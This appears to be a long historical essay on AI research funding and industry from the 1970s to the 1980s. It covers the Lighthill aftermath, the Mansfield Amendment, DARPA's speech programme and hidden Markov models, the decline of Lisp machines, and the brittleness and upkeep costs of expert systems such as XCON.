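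Needham had been one of Lighthill's supporters, so the SRC had not simply replaced its sceptics with enthusiasts. Howe attributes the change to the growing number of successful applications, especially expert systems. This fits the ceiling account fairly well, because sponsors returned when researchers had a more useful method. In 1986 Lighthill told a trade newsletter that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". But the Fifth Generation project had started in the meantime, and fear of Japan probably made British officials more generous, as it did American ones.

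The Alvey money let Edinburgh's department grow from 4 academic staff to 15. It also paid for much of a new speech technology centre, which the university opened in 1984 with a project on recognising continuous speech in real time. Alvey later became a precedent for British policy. Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, notes that a House of Lords committee on AI revisited the programme's evaluation, which he had helped to write.

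Lighthill read Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer's review and wrote to the research council's chairman, John Kingman, in November 1982. He claimed that the reorganisation after his own report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He said the atmosphere it created had allowed the university to continue its main AI work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his record and may have exaggerated the benefits, but he counted moving a difficult colleague out of the centre of the laboratory among the report's successes, a result unrelated to the combinatorial explosion.

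Lighthill was probably right about the general-purpose programs of 1972. But researchers at MIT and Stanford faced the same technical limits and seem to have kept most of their funding, so those limits cannot explain why Britain treated AI more harshly. The SRC's decision was probably more administrative than technical. It had to decide whether to buy costly American computers for a small field whose leading laboratory was divided, and Lighthill gave it a respectable scientific reason to hold back.

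## The Mansfield Amendment and ARPA's speech programme

Accounts of the American AI winter often blame the Mansfield Amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. Congress passed it in November 1969, during the Vietnam War, as section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Any cuts it caused to AI research count as a funding shock.

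Mansfield was worried about universities' dependence on the military, not about computers. According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, he calculated that in fiscal 1970 the Defense Department would spend $311 million on the kind of basic research that universities do, compared with $277 million from the NSF. He wanted military funding of academic research cut to a quarter of the NSF's by the middle of 1971. Civilian agencies could make up the difference, but if they did not, he thought the loss "would not be a national calamity".

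The Pentagon at first replied that it already supported only relevant research and did not expect to need a new kind of review. This angered Mansfield. In December David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered managers to state each project's military purpose in writing and to end any project that had none.

### What the law stopped

Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check the results. GAO's report *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*, finished in June 1970, covers about 6,600 basic research projects.

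| Reviewing body | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Disqualified projects with fiscal 1970 money | Fiscal 1970 money involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 14 | $371,000 |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 134 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 72 | $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Most of this had already gone to the projects or paid for the services' own research, and the services cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. One year's funding understates the effect, because many projects had run for a decade or more. The Air Force's 72 disqualified projects had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have received more.

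Ordinary budget cuts did more damage than the Mansfield Amendment. A Pentagon official told Physics Today that the law would cost researchers less than the 13 to 15 per cent cut the Department already had to make in basic and applied research. In Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, the Air Force's head of research said that the law mainly determined which programmes would lose money when the budget was cut. Some researchers who blamed Mansfield for losing their grants therefore lost them because the budget had shrunk.

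The Pentagon gave its reviewers no common standard, and they disagreed widely. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that a field office had rejected. In the Navy, the first two levels of review rejected 5 of 200 physics projects, but the final number of rejections was 47. Officials told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any research look relevant. The rejected projects included work on tooth decay prevention, swan migration, and pure mathematics.

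AI research was easier to defend than research on swans because ARPA required only that a project have at least one possible military application. GAO doubted that some of ARPA's behavioural science met the law's standard, including a $9.6 million plan to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, but ARPA counted that as relevant too. The agency's director told Congress that its new managers had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and pushed the work towards defence. The director had reason to say this, having to explain why every project had passed the relevance test. But if the account is true, ARPA's turn towards military relevance began almost two years before the law.

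The people who ran ARPA's computing office also remembered the law as a nuisance. In *Understanding Queries and Signals*, Nilsson (2009) quotes Roberts, the office's director, as doubting that it had to drop a single project because of the law. Cordell Green, who managed the AI budget under Roberts, recalled that ARPA generally supported any AI work that looked good. He said defending that work "wasn't terribly difficult", because the Defense Department was a huge organisation that handled information and almost any advance in computing might help it.

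Congress soon relaxed the rule. The House voted in May 1970 to drop it, while Mansfield fought to keep it. The act for fiscal 1971 required only that research have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a potential relationship to a military function. The strict wording therefore applied to one year's appropriations.

Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, dates the restriction to 1973, just before the supposed winter. This is probably a mistake, because Haigh cites Nilsson's history of the field, and Nilsson (2009), in *Progress in Natural Language Processing*, dates the law to November 1969 and ARPA's change of name to DARPA to March 1972. A law from 1969 is a poor explanation for a sudden decline in 1974.

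### The remaining case for the law

The law could still have harmed AI without ending any of ARPA's projects. Roberts said it created considerable paperwork and made the office take on more development work, so that its programme as a whole would be easier to defend. Submissions to Congress emphasised AI's possible military uses and played down theory. An office that describes its research this way for several years may start choosing research that fits the description.

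Nilsson thinks the Mansfield Amendment may have mattered more than technical progress in turning AI towards applications during the 1970s. One example of this turn is the Information Sciences Institute in California, which was founded in 1972 to pursue applications and got much of its early money from DARPA. The National Research Council says the Defense Department moved several basic research programmes in computer science to the NSF because of the law. It also says the mood of the time led some members of Congress to question research on chess and draughts.

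All this suggests that what officials would pay for changed gradually. It does not explain why the pressure became much stronger in the middle of the decade, when a weaker form of the law had already been in force for years. The agency's directors matter more in explaining that increase.

### Heilmeier's demands

Stephen Lukasik, DARPA's director in the early 1970s, wanted milestones. Licklider, who was then running the computing office for the second time, thought that Lukasik was neither for nor against AI but that he suspected some of it was badly managed. In March 1975 Licklider asked Nilsson, who worked at SRI, for a chart of his project's planned tasks so that the office could mark the completed ones in red. Nilsson objects, as Earnest did at Stanford, that nobody can schedule basic research this way.

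George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, went further and told the computing office to draw up a "roadmap" listing what AI had achieved, which military problems it could already help with, and what it would deliver next. He had led the group at the electronics company RCA that invented the liquid crystal display, and according to Licklider he wanted to understand AI in the same way.

On 2 April 1975 Licklider sent leading AI researchers an email, which he called an Easter note, warning that DARPA now preferred not to support research unless some part of the military was ready to take over the results. Licklider was unhappy about this but could see why a new director would ask what national defence had gained from the more than $50 million the agency had spent on basic research over more than ten years.

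The note listed what Heilmeier thought the office could do:

- make computers read Morse code through noise and other signals
- detect key words in speech
- solve the Defense Department's "software problem"
- contribute to command and control, meaning the systems that commanders use to direct their forces
- do something useful in sonar.

Some AI work made it onto this list. Two DARPA officials, Floyd Hollister and David Russell, persuaded the agency's managers to count work on querying databases in English as command and control. The office was also taking up HASP, Feigenbaum's project for interpreting underwater sound. In 1976 DARPA started a programme on interpreting aerial photographs and similar images, which was planned for five years but lasted more than twenty. Researchers with no obvious military customer did worse, which is consistent with the planned reduction in the agency's most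 general AI budget line.

Skinner describes Heilmeier more generously, as a "brilliant and controversial tactician" who mediated between the Pentagon's leaders and researchers who wanted to choose their own problems. The two views are compatible, because a director who found military uses for AI may have protected the field from worse cuts while making life harder for people whose work had no such use.

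Heilmeier's doubts were partly technical too. The National Research Council says that Lighthill's survey led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme. The panel included some leading AI researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and informed Heilmeier, then a senior defence research official. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the British report "didn't affect this country". Whatever prompted the review, if the AI researchers on the panel shared some of the doubts, Heilmeier had technical reasons for concern.

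The Mansfield Amendment probably made his demands easier to impose, since officials were already used to writing justifications. He would very likely have made them anyway, because they came from his view of what a defence agency should buy and from ten years of research that had produced little the military could use.

### The bargain over speech

The Speech Understanding Research programme is the clearest case for judging these decisions, because ARPA and the researchers had agreed on numerical targets at the start. When the programme ended, people could compare the results with those targets.

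Roberts wanted a computer that could understand continuous speech, in which people do not pause between words. Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee, was again the chief sceptic. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, he complained that speech researchers behaved like "mad scientists and untrustworthy engineers". He argued that performance would stay very limited unless a machine understood what people said almost as well as a native speaker. A National Academy of Sciences committee that he led also advised against the programme, but Roberts went ahead.

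In 1970 a study group under Newell reduced Roberts's proposal to a version its members thought had a "moderate chance of success". They replaced the telephone with a good microphone and allowed a highly artificial grammar. The table compares both versions with Harpy, the most successful program that resulted.

| | Roberts's request | Study group's target | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
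| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Many, cooperative, with a general American accent | Five in the test |
| Errors | Under 10 per cent | Under 10 per cent | Under 5 per cent |
| Processing time | A few times the length of the speech | A few times the length of the speech | About 75 times the length of the speech |
| Ready by | 1973 | 1976 | September 1976 |

Here the researchers promised less than their sponsor wanted, which hardly fits the view that overpromising brought on the cuts. ARPA accepted the reduced targets and in October 1971 began spending about $3 million a year. The plan was for five years of research, then a five-year continuation. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, SRI, and the companies Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation.

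### How Harpy worked

Bruce Lowerre built Harpy at Carnegie Mellon for his doctorate. The system answered spoken questions about a set of summaries of AI papers, such as whether any were by a particular author. Its grammar allowed only questions of this sort.

The builders combined the grammar, the possible pronunciations of each word and the ways neighbouring words run together into a network of 15,000 nodes. Each node represented one speech sound, roughly a vowel or a consonant, and each path through the network was one way of saying one permitted sentence. Each node also had a template of its sound's typical frequency pattern. A speaker read about 700 sentences to create the templates, and each new speaker read about 20 to adjust them.

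To recognise a sentence, Harpy worked through the recording in order:

1. It divided the recording into segments that probably contained one sound each.
2. It compared the first segment with the templates of all the sounds that could start a sentence, and kept the best few matches.
3. It extended each of these to every sound that could come next, compared the next segment with those templates, and again kept only the best few paths.
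4. At the end of the recording, it gave the words along the best remaining path.

This method, called beam search, controlled the combinatorial explosion. If three sounds can follow each sound and a recording has 50 segments, there are 3⁵⁰ paths, or about 7 × 10²³. A program that keeps the best ten paths at each step makes at most 10 × 3 × 50 = 1,500 comparisons. It can discard the correct path early because of one badly pronounced sound, but Nilsson says that Harpy's final path was usually correct.

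But Harpy could store every permitted sentence in advance only because people had limited it to a small subject. It resembled SHRDLU in that respect, and its score does not show how well the method would have worked on ordinary conversation.

Speed was a different kind of limit, not a technical ceiling, because waiting for better hardware would have solved the problem. Harpy needed about 30 million computer instructions for each second of speech, and its computer executed 0.4 million a second, so one second of speech took 75 seconds to process. If computers double in speed every two years, they become 75 times faster in about twelve and a half years.

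### Whether the programme succeeded

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two programs, Harpy and Hearsay-II, on 8 September 1976. BBN demonstrated its program, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), two days later.

| Program | Sentences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 100, from three men and two women | Understood over 95 per cent |
| Hearsay-II | 23 | 81 per cent correct word for word; 91 per cent led to the right database request |
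| HWIM | Two sets of 64, from three men | 41 per cent answered correctly and another 23 per cent nearly so |
| SRI and System Development Corporation's joint program | None | Never formally tested, after trouble getting access to a computer |

The scores are hard to compare because the programs faced different sentences, and HWIM had to answer questions about a travel budget. HWIM's builders had also used 31 of its test sentences while designing it, though it still did worst. Dennis Klatt of MIT, who reviewed the programme, found it unclear whether the three programs differed greatly in ability, but concluded that only Harpy had met ARPA's goals.

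Some researchers and DARPA managers denied that even Harpy had met the programme's targets. According to the National Research Council, nobody had settled the details of testing when the programme began. The speed target, "a few times real time", was especially vague. Harpy took 75 times real time, which Nilsson counts as "a few" only by reading the phrase generously, and a sponsor could reasonably have refused to do so. However, Harpy did meet the study group's targets for vocabulary and accuracy.

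DARPA then declined to fund the planned continuation. According to Nilsson, Heilmeier's reasons were that none of the programs worked in real time or handled a large enough vocabulary. He concluded that speech understanding was still basic research, which an agency such as the NSF should support. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people.

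Heilmeier was right that Harpy was far from a usable product, but the 1971 targets did not require one. They described a research result, which DARPA judged five years later by its military usefulness. The refusal was therefore closer to a funding shock than to a judgment that the method had failed, although DARPA would have found it much harder to turn down a program that responded immediately.

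The cut was also only partial. DARPA still planned to spend about half as much on speech processing in fiscal 1977 as it had the year before, though some of that money may have been for other work, such as finding key words, which was on Heilmeier's list.

The demonstrations of September 1976 show that the programme ran its full five years. DARPA cancelled the second five years, and it had the test results when it decided. Popular accounts sometimes say that DARPA cancelled the programme in 1974, and the online article *AI winter* dates the agency's "frustration" with it to 1971–75. The 1974 date makes it look as if the agency gave up halfway, before Heilmeier arrived and before anyone had tested the programs.

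### Hidden Markov models

The programme's most important result came from Dragon, a system that took no part in the final tests. James Baker, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, chose the name to show that it was a different kind of beast from the other systems. He used probabilities instead of the rules of English that the others relied on.

Let *x* be a string of words and *y* the recorded sound. The program needs the most probable *x* given *y*. By Bayes's rule,

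p(*x* | *y*) = p(*y* | *x*) p(*x*) / p(*y*).

The recording is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore p(*y*) and choose the words for which p(*y* | *x*) p(*x*) is largest. Here p(*y* | *x*) measures how well the words fit the sound, and p(*x*) measures how likely people are to say them. For example, "recognize speech" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach". Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" one and a half times as well, but people say "recognize speech" fifty times as often. Then "recognize speech" is about 33 times as probable, and the program should choose it.

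Nobody could measure these probabilities for every possible sentence. Baker simplified the problem by assuming that each item in a sequence depends only on the one before it:

p(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = p(*x*₁) p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) … p(*x*ₙ | *x*ₙ₋₁).

A sequence of this kind is called a Markov process, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. It is "hidden" because the program receives only the sound and must infer the words and speech sounds behind it. A hidden Markov model gives the probability of each step in the hidden sequence and of each piece of sound those steps might produce. The program can estimate these probabilities from recordings of people reading sample sentences.

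The assumption is false for real language. In "the dogs in the park were barking", "were" depends on "dogs", four words earlier. But the assumption makes the search much easier. If two paths reach the same point in the model at the same moment, nothing earlier on either path affects what comes next, so the program can safely drop the less probable one. With 100 states and 50 steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths, but the program needs only about 100 × 100 × 50 = 500,000 comparisons to find the best. Unlike beam search, this method never discards the best path.

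Lighthill had doubted that search could cope with large problems, but Baker avoided the combinatorial explosion in speech recognition by using a cruder model of language. The early evidence was limited. In its first test with live speech, Dragon recognised every word of nine sentences about chess moves.

### From Dragon to dictation

James Baker and Janet Baker, who had worked on the approach together, finished their doctorates in 1975 and joined IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group was also using statistics to recognise speech. The Bakers wrote a program there with a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it took a large IBM computer about an hour to decode one sentence. They grew impatient with IBM's reluctance to sell something simpler and left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. Exxon gave up on speech recognition less than three years later, and the Bakers founded Dragon Systems in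 1982.

Dragon Systems survived on custom projects, simpler products and government research contracts. DARPA had returned to speech research in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing, and began paying the company in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program for personal computers that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Every leading speech company eventually adopted hidden Markov models, although neural networks have since replaced them in the best systems.

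DARPA had also learned from the quarrel over testing. In the new programme, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand, and every group took part in yearly evaluations. As a result, the most successful techniques spread quickly. According to the National Research Council, the evaluations may also have discouraged researchers from trying very different approaches.

### A cut or a change of method

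The timing of DARPA's refusal to continue the programme supports the funding account. The refusal came a year after Baker's doctorate, when the programme had just produced the method that would eventually work, so the agency was wrong if it thought speech recognition had reached a limit.

It is less clear that the refusal caused much delay. IBM kept paying for the same approach and still had no continuous dictation program for personal computers until 1997. The hour of computing needed per sentence suggests that slow machines were a large part of the reason, and DARPA money could not have fixed that in 1976. More money might have trained more researchers and improved the models sooner, but the product would probably still not have been possible until computers were cheap and fast.

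The ceiling account is more plausible as a claim about one method. Speech researchers no longer use the design of Hearsay-II, in which about 40 specialised routines combined guesses about sounds, syllables and words. The approach that replaced it came largely from outside AI. L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, helped introduce its mathematics in the 1960s. Pierce was also wrong to argue that a machine would have to understand speech to recognise it well. Many of the AI researchers he criticised had made a similar assumption, which is why they put so much effort into grammar and meaning.

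However, Baker was already working on the new approach in the same department while DARPA was paying for the old one, so the researchers did not need a funding cut to make them change methods. When the agency refused the continuation, it withdrew support from both approaches.

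## What sank the AI companies of the 1980s

Two AI industries declined at about the same time in the second half of the 1980s. One made Lisp machines, and the other sold expert systems and the software for building them. Both had grown out of the same university laboratories and shared many customers, but their declines may have had different causes. If Lisp machines failed only because customers switched to cheaper machines that did the same work, AI's methods were not at fault. If customers stopped wanting expert systems, the methods may have reached a limit.

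### What a Lisp machine did in hardware

Lisp stores almost everything, including programs, as lists. Each link in a list holds two memory addresses, one for an item and one for the next link. On the PDP-10 that most American AI researchers used, both addresses had to fit into one 36-bit word. This left 18 bits for each address, as Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc*, a study of the company that led the Lisp machine market. A program could therefore refer to only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, places in memory, too few for a large expert system.

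Lisp was also slow on ordinary processors. In most languages, the programmer declares whether a variable will hold a whole number, a decimal or some text. A Lisp variable can hold anything, so the computer has to check what it contains while the program runs. To add *x* and *y*, an ordinary processor needed separate instructions to check the type of *x*, check the type of *y*, choose the right kind of addition and add. These checks could make an addition take five times as long.

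A Lisp machine stored the type of each piece of data beside the data itself. In the original design, 4 bits of each 32-bit word recorded what the other 28 contained. The processor read these tags while performing an addition and discarded the result if the types were wrong. Symbolics pointed out in a technical summary that the tags also let the processor block illegal operations, so programmers found their mistakes sooner.

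The machines had special instructions for garbage collection too. Lisp programs constantly create lists and then stop using them, and the computer has to find the unused lists and reclaim their memory. On most systems this caused noticeable pauses. Lisp machine code was also compact. A short factorial program took 160 bits on MIT's prototype and 576 on the PDP-10.

Russell Noftsker, a founder of Symbolics and for years its chief executive, claimed that a Lisp programmer was ten times as productive on one of its machines as on DEC's VAX. He was selling the machines, but many users admired their software, which included windows, a mouse interface and tools for correcting a program while it ran.

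An ordinary computer with enough memory could run the same AI programs as this hardware and reach the same answers, only more slowly. The Lisp machine business therefore depended on ordinary computers remaining slow at Lisp.

### Four makers and about 7,000 machines

Richard Greenblatt and Tom Knight began designing the Lisp machine at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974. By 1980 other laboratories wanted copies, and people from MIT founded two companies to make them, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Texas Instruments bought a quarter of LMI in 1983 and later brought out its own machine. Xerox sold machines designed in its own laboratories.

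Phillips's history of the industry, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), draws on interviews with people who worked in it. It puts the market at about $200 million in 1986 and gives the market shares in the table. The Symbolics prices come from Graylin and colleagues. The Explorer price comes from a May 1988 news article by Glenn Zorpette, which Horton (1988), in *Re*, reposted to an online discussion group.

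| Company | Machines and prices | Share of sales in 1986 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | 3600 series, $36,000 to $125,000 in 1988 | 58% | Filed for bankruptcy in January 1993 |
| LMI | About $100,000 for its earliest model | 13% | Filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 |
| Texas Instruments | Explorer, $40,000 | 12% | Discontinued the Explorer in 1991 |
| Xerox | 1185 and 1186, $9,995 and $15,865 in 1985 | 9% | Moved the business into a new company in 1988 and closed it in 1989 |

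Harvey Newquist, who edited an industry newsletter, estimated in 1988 that customers worldwide had some 7,000 Lisp machines, and suggested that there might be more machines than experienced Lisp programmers. Dan Weinreb, who co-founded Symbolics and had reason to defend it, calls that suggestion hyperbole in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. But even a company that sold a machine to every Lisp programmer would have had a small market.

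### What the same speed cost on a Sun

Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose Unix workstations, and two software companies, Lucid and Franz, sold versions of Lisp for them. The Knowledge Systems Laboratory at Stanford, where Feigenbaum worked, wanted to know how these workstations compared with Lisp machines. Between October 1987 and January 1989, Richard Acuff timed two of the laboratory's programs on 22 combinations of computer and Lisp software. One program, BB1, repeatedly added items to a shared store of data, looked them up and deleted them. The other, SOAR, solved a puzzle with eight sliding tiles.

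Memory was expensive, so a fair comparison requires pricing the machines as Acuff tested them. Shortliffe lists their configurations in *Lisp Performance Studies*, and the Sun 3/60 had 24 megabytes of memory. Sun Microsystems (1988) charged $13,950 for a 3/60 with a monochrome screen, a 141-megabyte disk and 4 megabytes of memory, and another $17,000 to bring the memory up to 24 megabytes, for a total of $30,950.

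No price has turned up for the Symbolics 3645 that Acuff tested. The closest substitute is the similar 3650, which cost $65,900 according to an announcement in the collection of the Computer History Museum. That price included 4 megabytes of memory, half as much as the tested machine had, so using it probably favours Symbolics. The Sun-4 price comes from the news service Tech Monitor's report on the machine's launch in 1987 and is for a version with 32 megabytes and a colour screen. Zorpette's article gives "more than" $50,000 for the Texas Instruments Explorer II and $15,000 to $25,000 for the microExplorer, a Lisp processor on a board inside an Apple Macintosh II. The table uses $50,000 and $25,000.

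The last two columns show each machine's price divided by the number of times it could run the program in an hour. The Sun 3/60 finished BB1 in 73 seconds, so it could run the program 3,600 / 73 = 49.3 times an hour, and $30,950 / 49.3 is about $630.

| Machine | Price | BB1, seconds | SOAR, seconds | Price per hourly run of BB1 | Price per hourly run of SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3645 | $65,900 | 111 | 193 | $2,030 | $3,530 |
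| Sun 3/60 with Lucid Lisp | $30,950 | 73 | 187 | $630 | $1,610 |
| Sun-4 with Lucid Lisp | $85,500 | 56 | 58 | $1,330 | $1,380 |
| Texas Instruments Explorer II | $50,000 | 27 | 94 | $380 | $1,310 |
| Texas Instruments microExplorer | $25,000 | 33 | 154 | $230 | $1,070 |

For the same speed, a Symbolics cost about 3.2 times as much as a Sun 3/60 when running BB1 and 2.2 times as much when running SOAR. The Sun prices leave out the Lisp software, which Sun sold separately, but a copy would have had to cost about $37,000 to close even the smaller gap. Still, the gap was narrower than people often suggest. Graylin and colleagues compare Symbolics' prices with a Sun that started at $14,000, but a Sun at that price had a sixth of the memory of Acuff's.

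Better software accounted for much of the Suns' progress. In autumn 1987, a Sun 3/75 with an older version of Franz's Lisp took 211 seconds on BB1. The following summer, the same model took 90 seconds with Lucid's Lisp. Symbolics could not stop other companies from writing better compilers.

Texas Instruments had the most surprising results. Its microExplorer, announced in March 1988, ran Lisp faster for the money than any Sun in the table. Acuff noted that the machine was weak at moving data between memory and disk, which the tests hardly involved, so it may have done worse on very large programs. Still, special hardware for Lisp could apparently compete on price in 1988, but Texas Instruments gave it up three years later.

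Weinreb argues convincingly that customers wanted computers for more than Lisp. Suns and competing workstations ran more and more Unix programs, and a company could spread the cost of a workstation across several uses. Software companies had little reason to write products for a machine that few people owned. According to Weinreb, only one, the maker of the computer-aided design program ICAD, ever sold a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics machines.

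Programmers had better reasons to stay. The Symbolics 3645 compiled BB1 in 257 seconds and SOAR in 252, while the Sun 3/60 took 551 and 569. People who write experimental software compile it many times a day. KSL advised buyers to give the programming environment at least as much weight as the speed tests. Yet KSL itself had 34 Texas Instruments Explorers and only two Symbolics machines, though manufacturers' gifts may have influenced that choice.

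### Symbolics' losses

The revenue figures in the next table come from Graylin and colleagues. Zorpette's article gives the losses, and Tech Monitor the profit for 1986.

| Fiscal year | Products | Training, consulting and other services | Total revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million | Profit of $3.1 million in the second quarter |
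| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million | Loss of over $25 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million | Loss of $7.2 million in the first half |

Symbolics' product sales fell by 45 per cent in two years. Its losses began before 1987, the usual date for the collapse. The company lost $18.1 million, after one-off charges, in the first quarter of fiscal 1987. Tech Monitor reports that the first quarter of fiscal 1988 ended on 4 October 1987, so the same quarter a year earlier would have ended around the start of October 1986, and Symbolics was already in serious trouble by that autumn.

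Tech Monitor blamed Symbolics' troubles on AI software companies such as Carnegie Group, which were hurrying to rewrite their tools in the programming language C so that customers could run them on general-purpose computers. Symbolics responded by laying off 160 people, 17 per cent of its staff. But the software companies were rewriting their tools because they expected to sell more of them, and an expert system gives the same advice in C as in Lisp. Cheaper substitutes seem to have ruined Symbolics without harming the technique that people used its machines for.

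Graylin and colleagues put more of the blame on Symbolics's managers. The company designed its own monitors and laser printers, and in 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development. It delivered its 3600 series about a year late and its next generation of machines about two years late. Phillips adds that in 1986 Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. For years, the company also refused to sell its much-admired software to people who did not want its hardware.

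Symbolics was also slow to offer a cheap machine. Its entry-level 3620 cost $49,900, according to another announcement at the Computer History Museum. In late 1988 it began selling the MacIvory, a Macintosh with a Symbolics processor, for $21,900. An early MacIvory took 129 seconds to run BB1, nearly four times as long as the microExplorer. Tech Monitor reported that the company's next large workstation, due in March 1989, would cost $64,900.

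These mistakes probably made the losses larger and recovery harder, but they do not explain why everybody else left the market. Texas Instruments and Xerox were large, established companies that sold cheaper machines than Symbolics and could afford to lose money for a while. Tech Monitor reports that Texas Instruments' AI and industrial automation business made a loss in 1987, partly because a major customer, presumably LMI, had gone bankrupt. When four such different companies fail in the same market within about six years, the market is a more likely cause than their managers. Many customers also depended on DARPA grants, so the agency's cuts at the end of the decade would have deepened the slump.

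### How an expert system fails

An expert system consists of a list of facts about the case, a collection of rules, and a program called an inference engine. The engine finds a rule whose conditions match the facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the list, and repeats this until no rule adds a new fact.

Suppose a computer manufacturer uses three rules to complete customers' orders:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
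2. If the order includes a controller but no free slot to put it in, add an expansion cabinet.
3. If the order includes an expansion cabinet, add a power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose slots are all full. The engine applies rule 1 and adds a controller. Rule 2 now matches, so the engine adds a cabinet, and then it applies rule 3 and adds a power supply. The order is correct, and the engine can explain it by listing the rules it applied.

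The next customer already has a complete computer and orders one disk drive as a spare. The order has no controller, so the engine adds one. The order also has no computer, and therefore no free slot for the controller, so the engine adds a cabinet and then a power supply. The customer is billed for all of it. A new employee with no training would have noticed that something was wrong, but the program has no information about what a spare is or why anybody would want one.

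This kind of failure is called brittleness. The program worked well on the cases its builders had in mind and badly on a slightly different one, and nothing in its output indicated lower confidence. Someone can fix rule 1 by adding "unless the drive is a spare". But if a customer orders a drive to replace a broken one, or to use with a controller from another manufacturer, the rule needs another exception. A faster computer would not help, because it would apply the same rules and produce the same wrong order.

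The builders had to get the exceptions from experts. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed an expert, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. This method catches mistakes that appear in the test cases, but it is much less likely to catch an exception like the spare disk drive, because an expert who has never been asked about spares may not think to mention them.

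Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional, which may be true of a narrow subject that never changes. But rules affect one another. In the example, a mistake in rule 1 set off rules 2 and 3. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules, as it does with the statements in a theorem-proving program, and 480 rules make 114,960 pairs. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but whoever changes a rule has to know which ones are related.

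Doug Lenat hoped that the Cyc project's store of everyday knowledge would fix brittleness. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program was supposed to learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but according to Haigh, a single consistent store of knowledge proved impossible to build. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since the project has continued for decades.

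### XCON's savings and its upkeep

XCON was DEC's name for R1, John McDermott's configuration program. Customers could order a VAX with many combinations of parts, and XCON worked out what the factory had to assemble. It eliminated a long process of review and testing, and almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems reported that this had cut months from delivery times.

Accounts of what XCON saved differ by a factor of six. Haigh writes that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year, while some popular accounts give $40 million over six years, or about $6.7 million a year. The higher figure is better founded because it comes from DEC, the only organisation that could have calculated it. But it also covers a related system, and DEC is unlikely to have underestimated the savings from its most famous program. The lower figure might also describe XCON's early years,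 before DEC used it as widely.

The difference matters because of the cost of upkeep. In 1989, 59 people maintained DEC's expert systems. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, including overheads, the total was $5.9 million. A saving of $40 million would easily justify that, but a saving of $6.7 million would barely cover it, and DEC would have had little reason to keep so many people on the work. The size of the staff is therefore some evidence for the higher figure, at least for the late 1980s.

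Even on the higher figure, most companies could not have copied DEC. A manufacturer with a tenth of DEC's orders and equally complicated products would save about $4 million a year. After costs, it would lose $1.9 million with the same staff as DEC and gain only about $1 million with half the staff. XCON suited DEC, which configured a great many computers, because the savings depend on how often a company uses the rules, while the cost depends on how many rules there are and how often they change.

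Haigh notes that the shortage of people who could do the work also drove up wages, so few companies could afford to keep an AI group going. Horton quotes Thomas Martin, who directed the AI programme at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, making a similar point about Lisp machines. Martin said the industry had "vastly underrated" how much training people needed to use the technology effectively.

### Why databases sold and expert systems did not

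Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies bought in the same decade, often through the same computing departments. If falling hardware prices or a general loss of interest in new software had ended the expert-system boom, the database companies should have suffered too, but they thrived.

The most important difference between databases and expert systems was probably how much work they needed when a customer's business changed. A company that starts selling a new disk drive can add it to a database as another row in a table, without changing the software that searches the table. Adding the drive to an expert system may require new rules about where it fits and what it works with, which somebody then has to check against the old ones. The same database program can also hold payrolls, stock lists and airline bookings. An inference engine can be reused too, but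 only once someone has supplied rules for the new subject, and the rules were the expensive part.

Databases also performed an easier task. A search for every customer in Ohio has a definite answer, so buyers could tell whether the product worked, but it may take years to learn whether a program's advice about a loan was sound.

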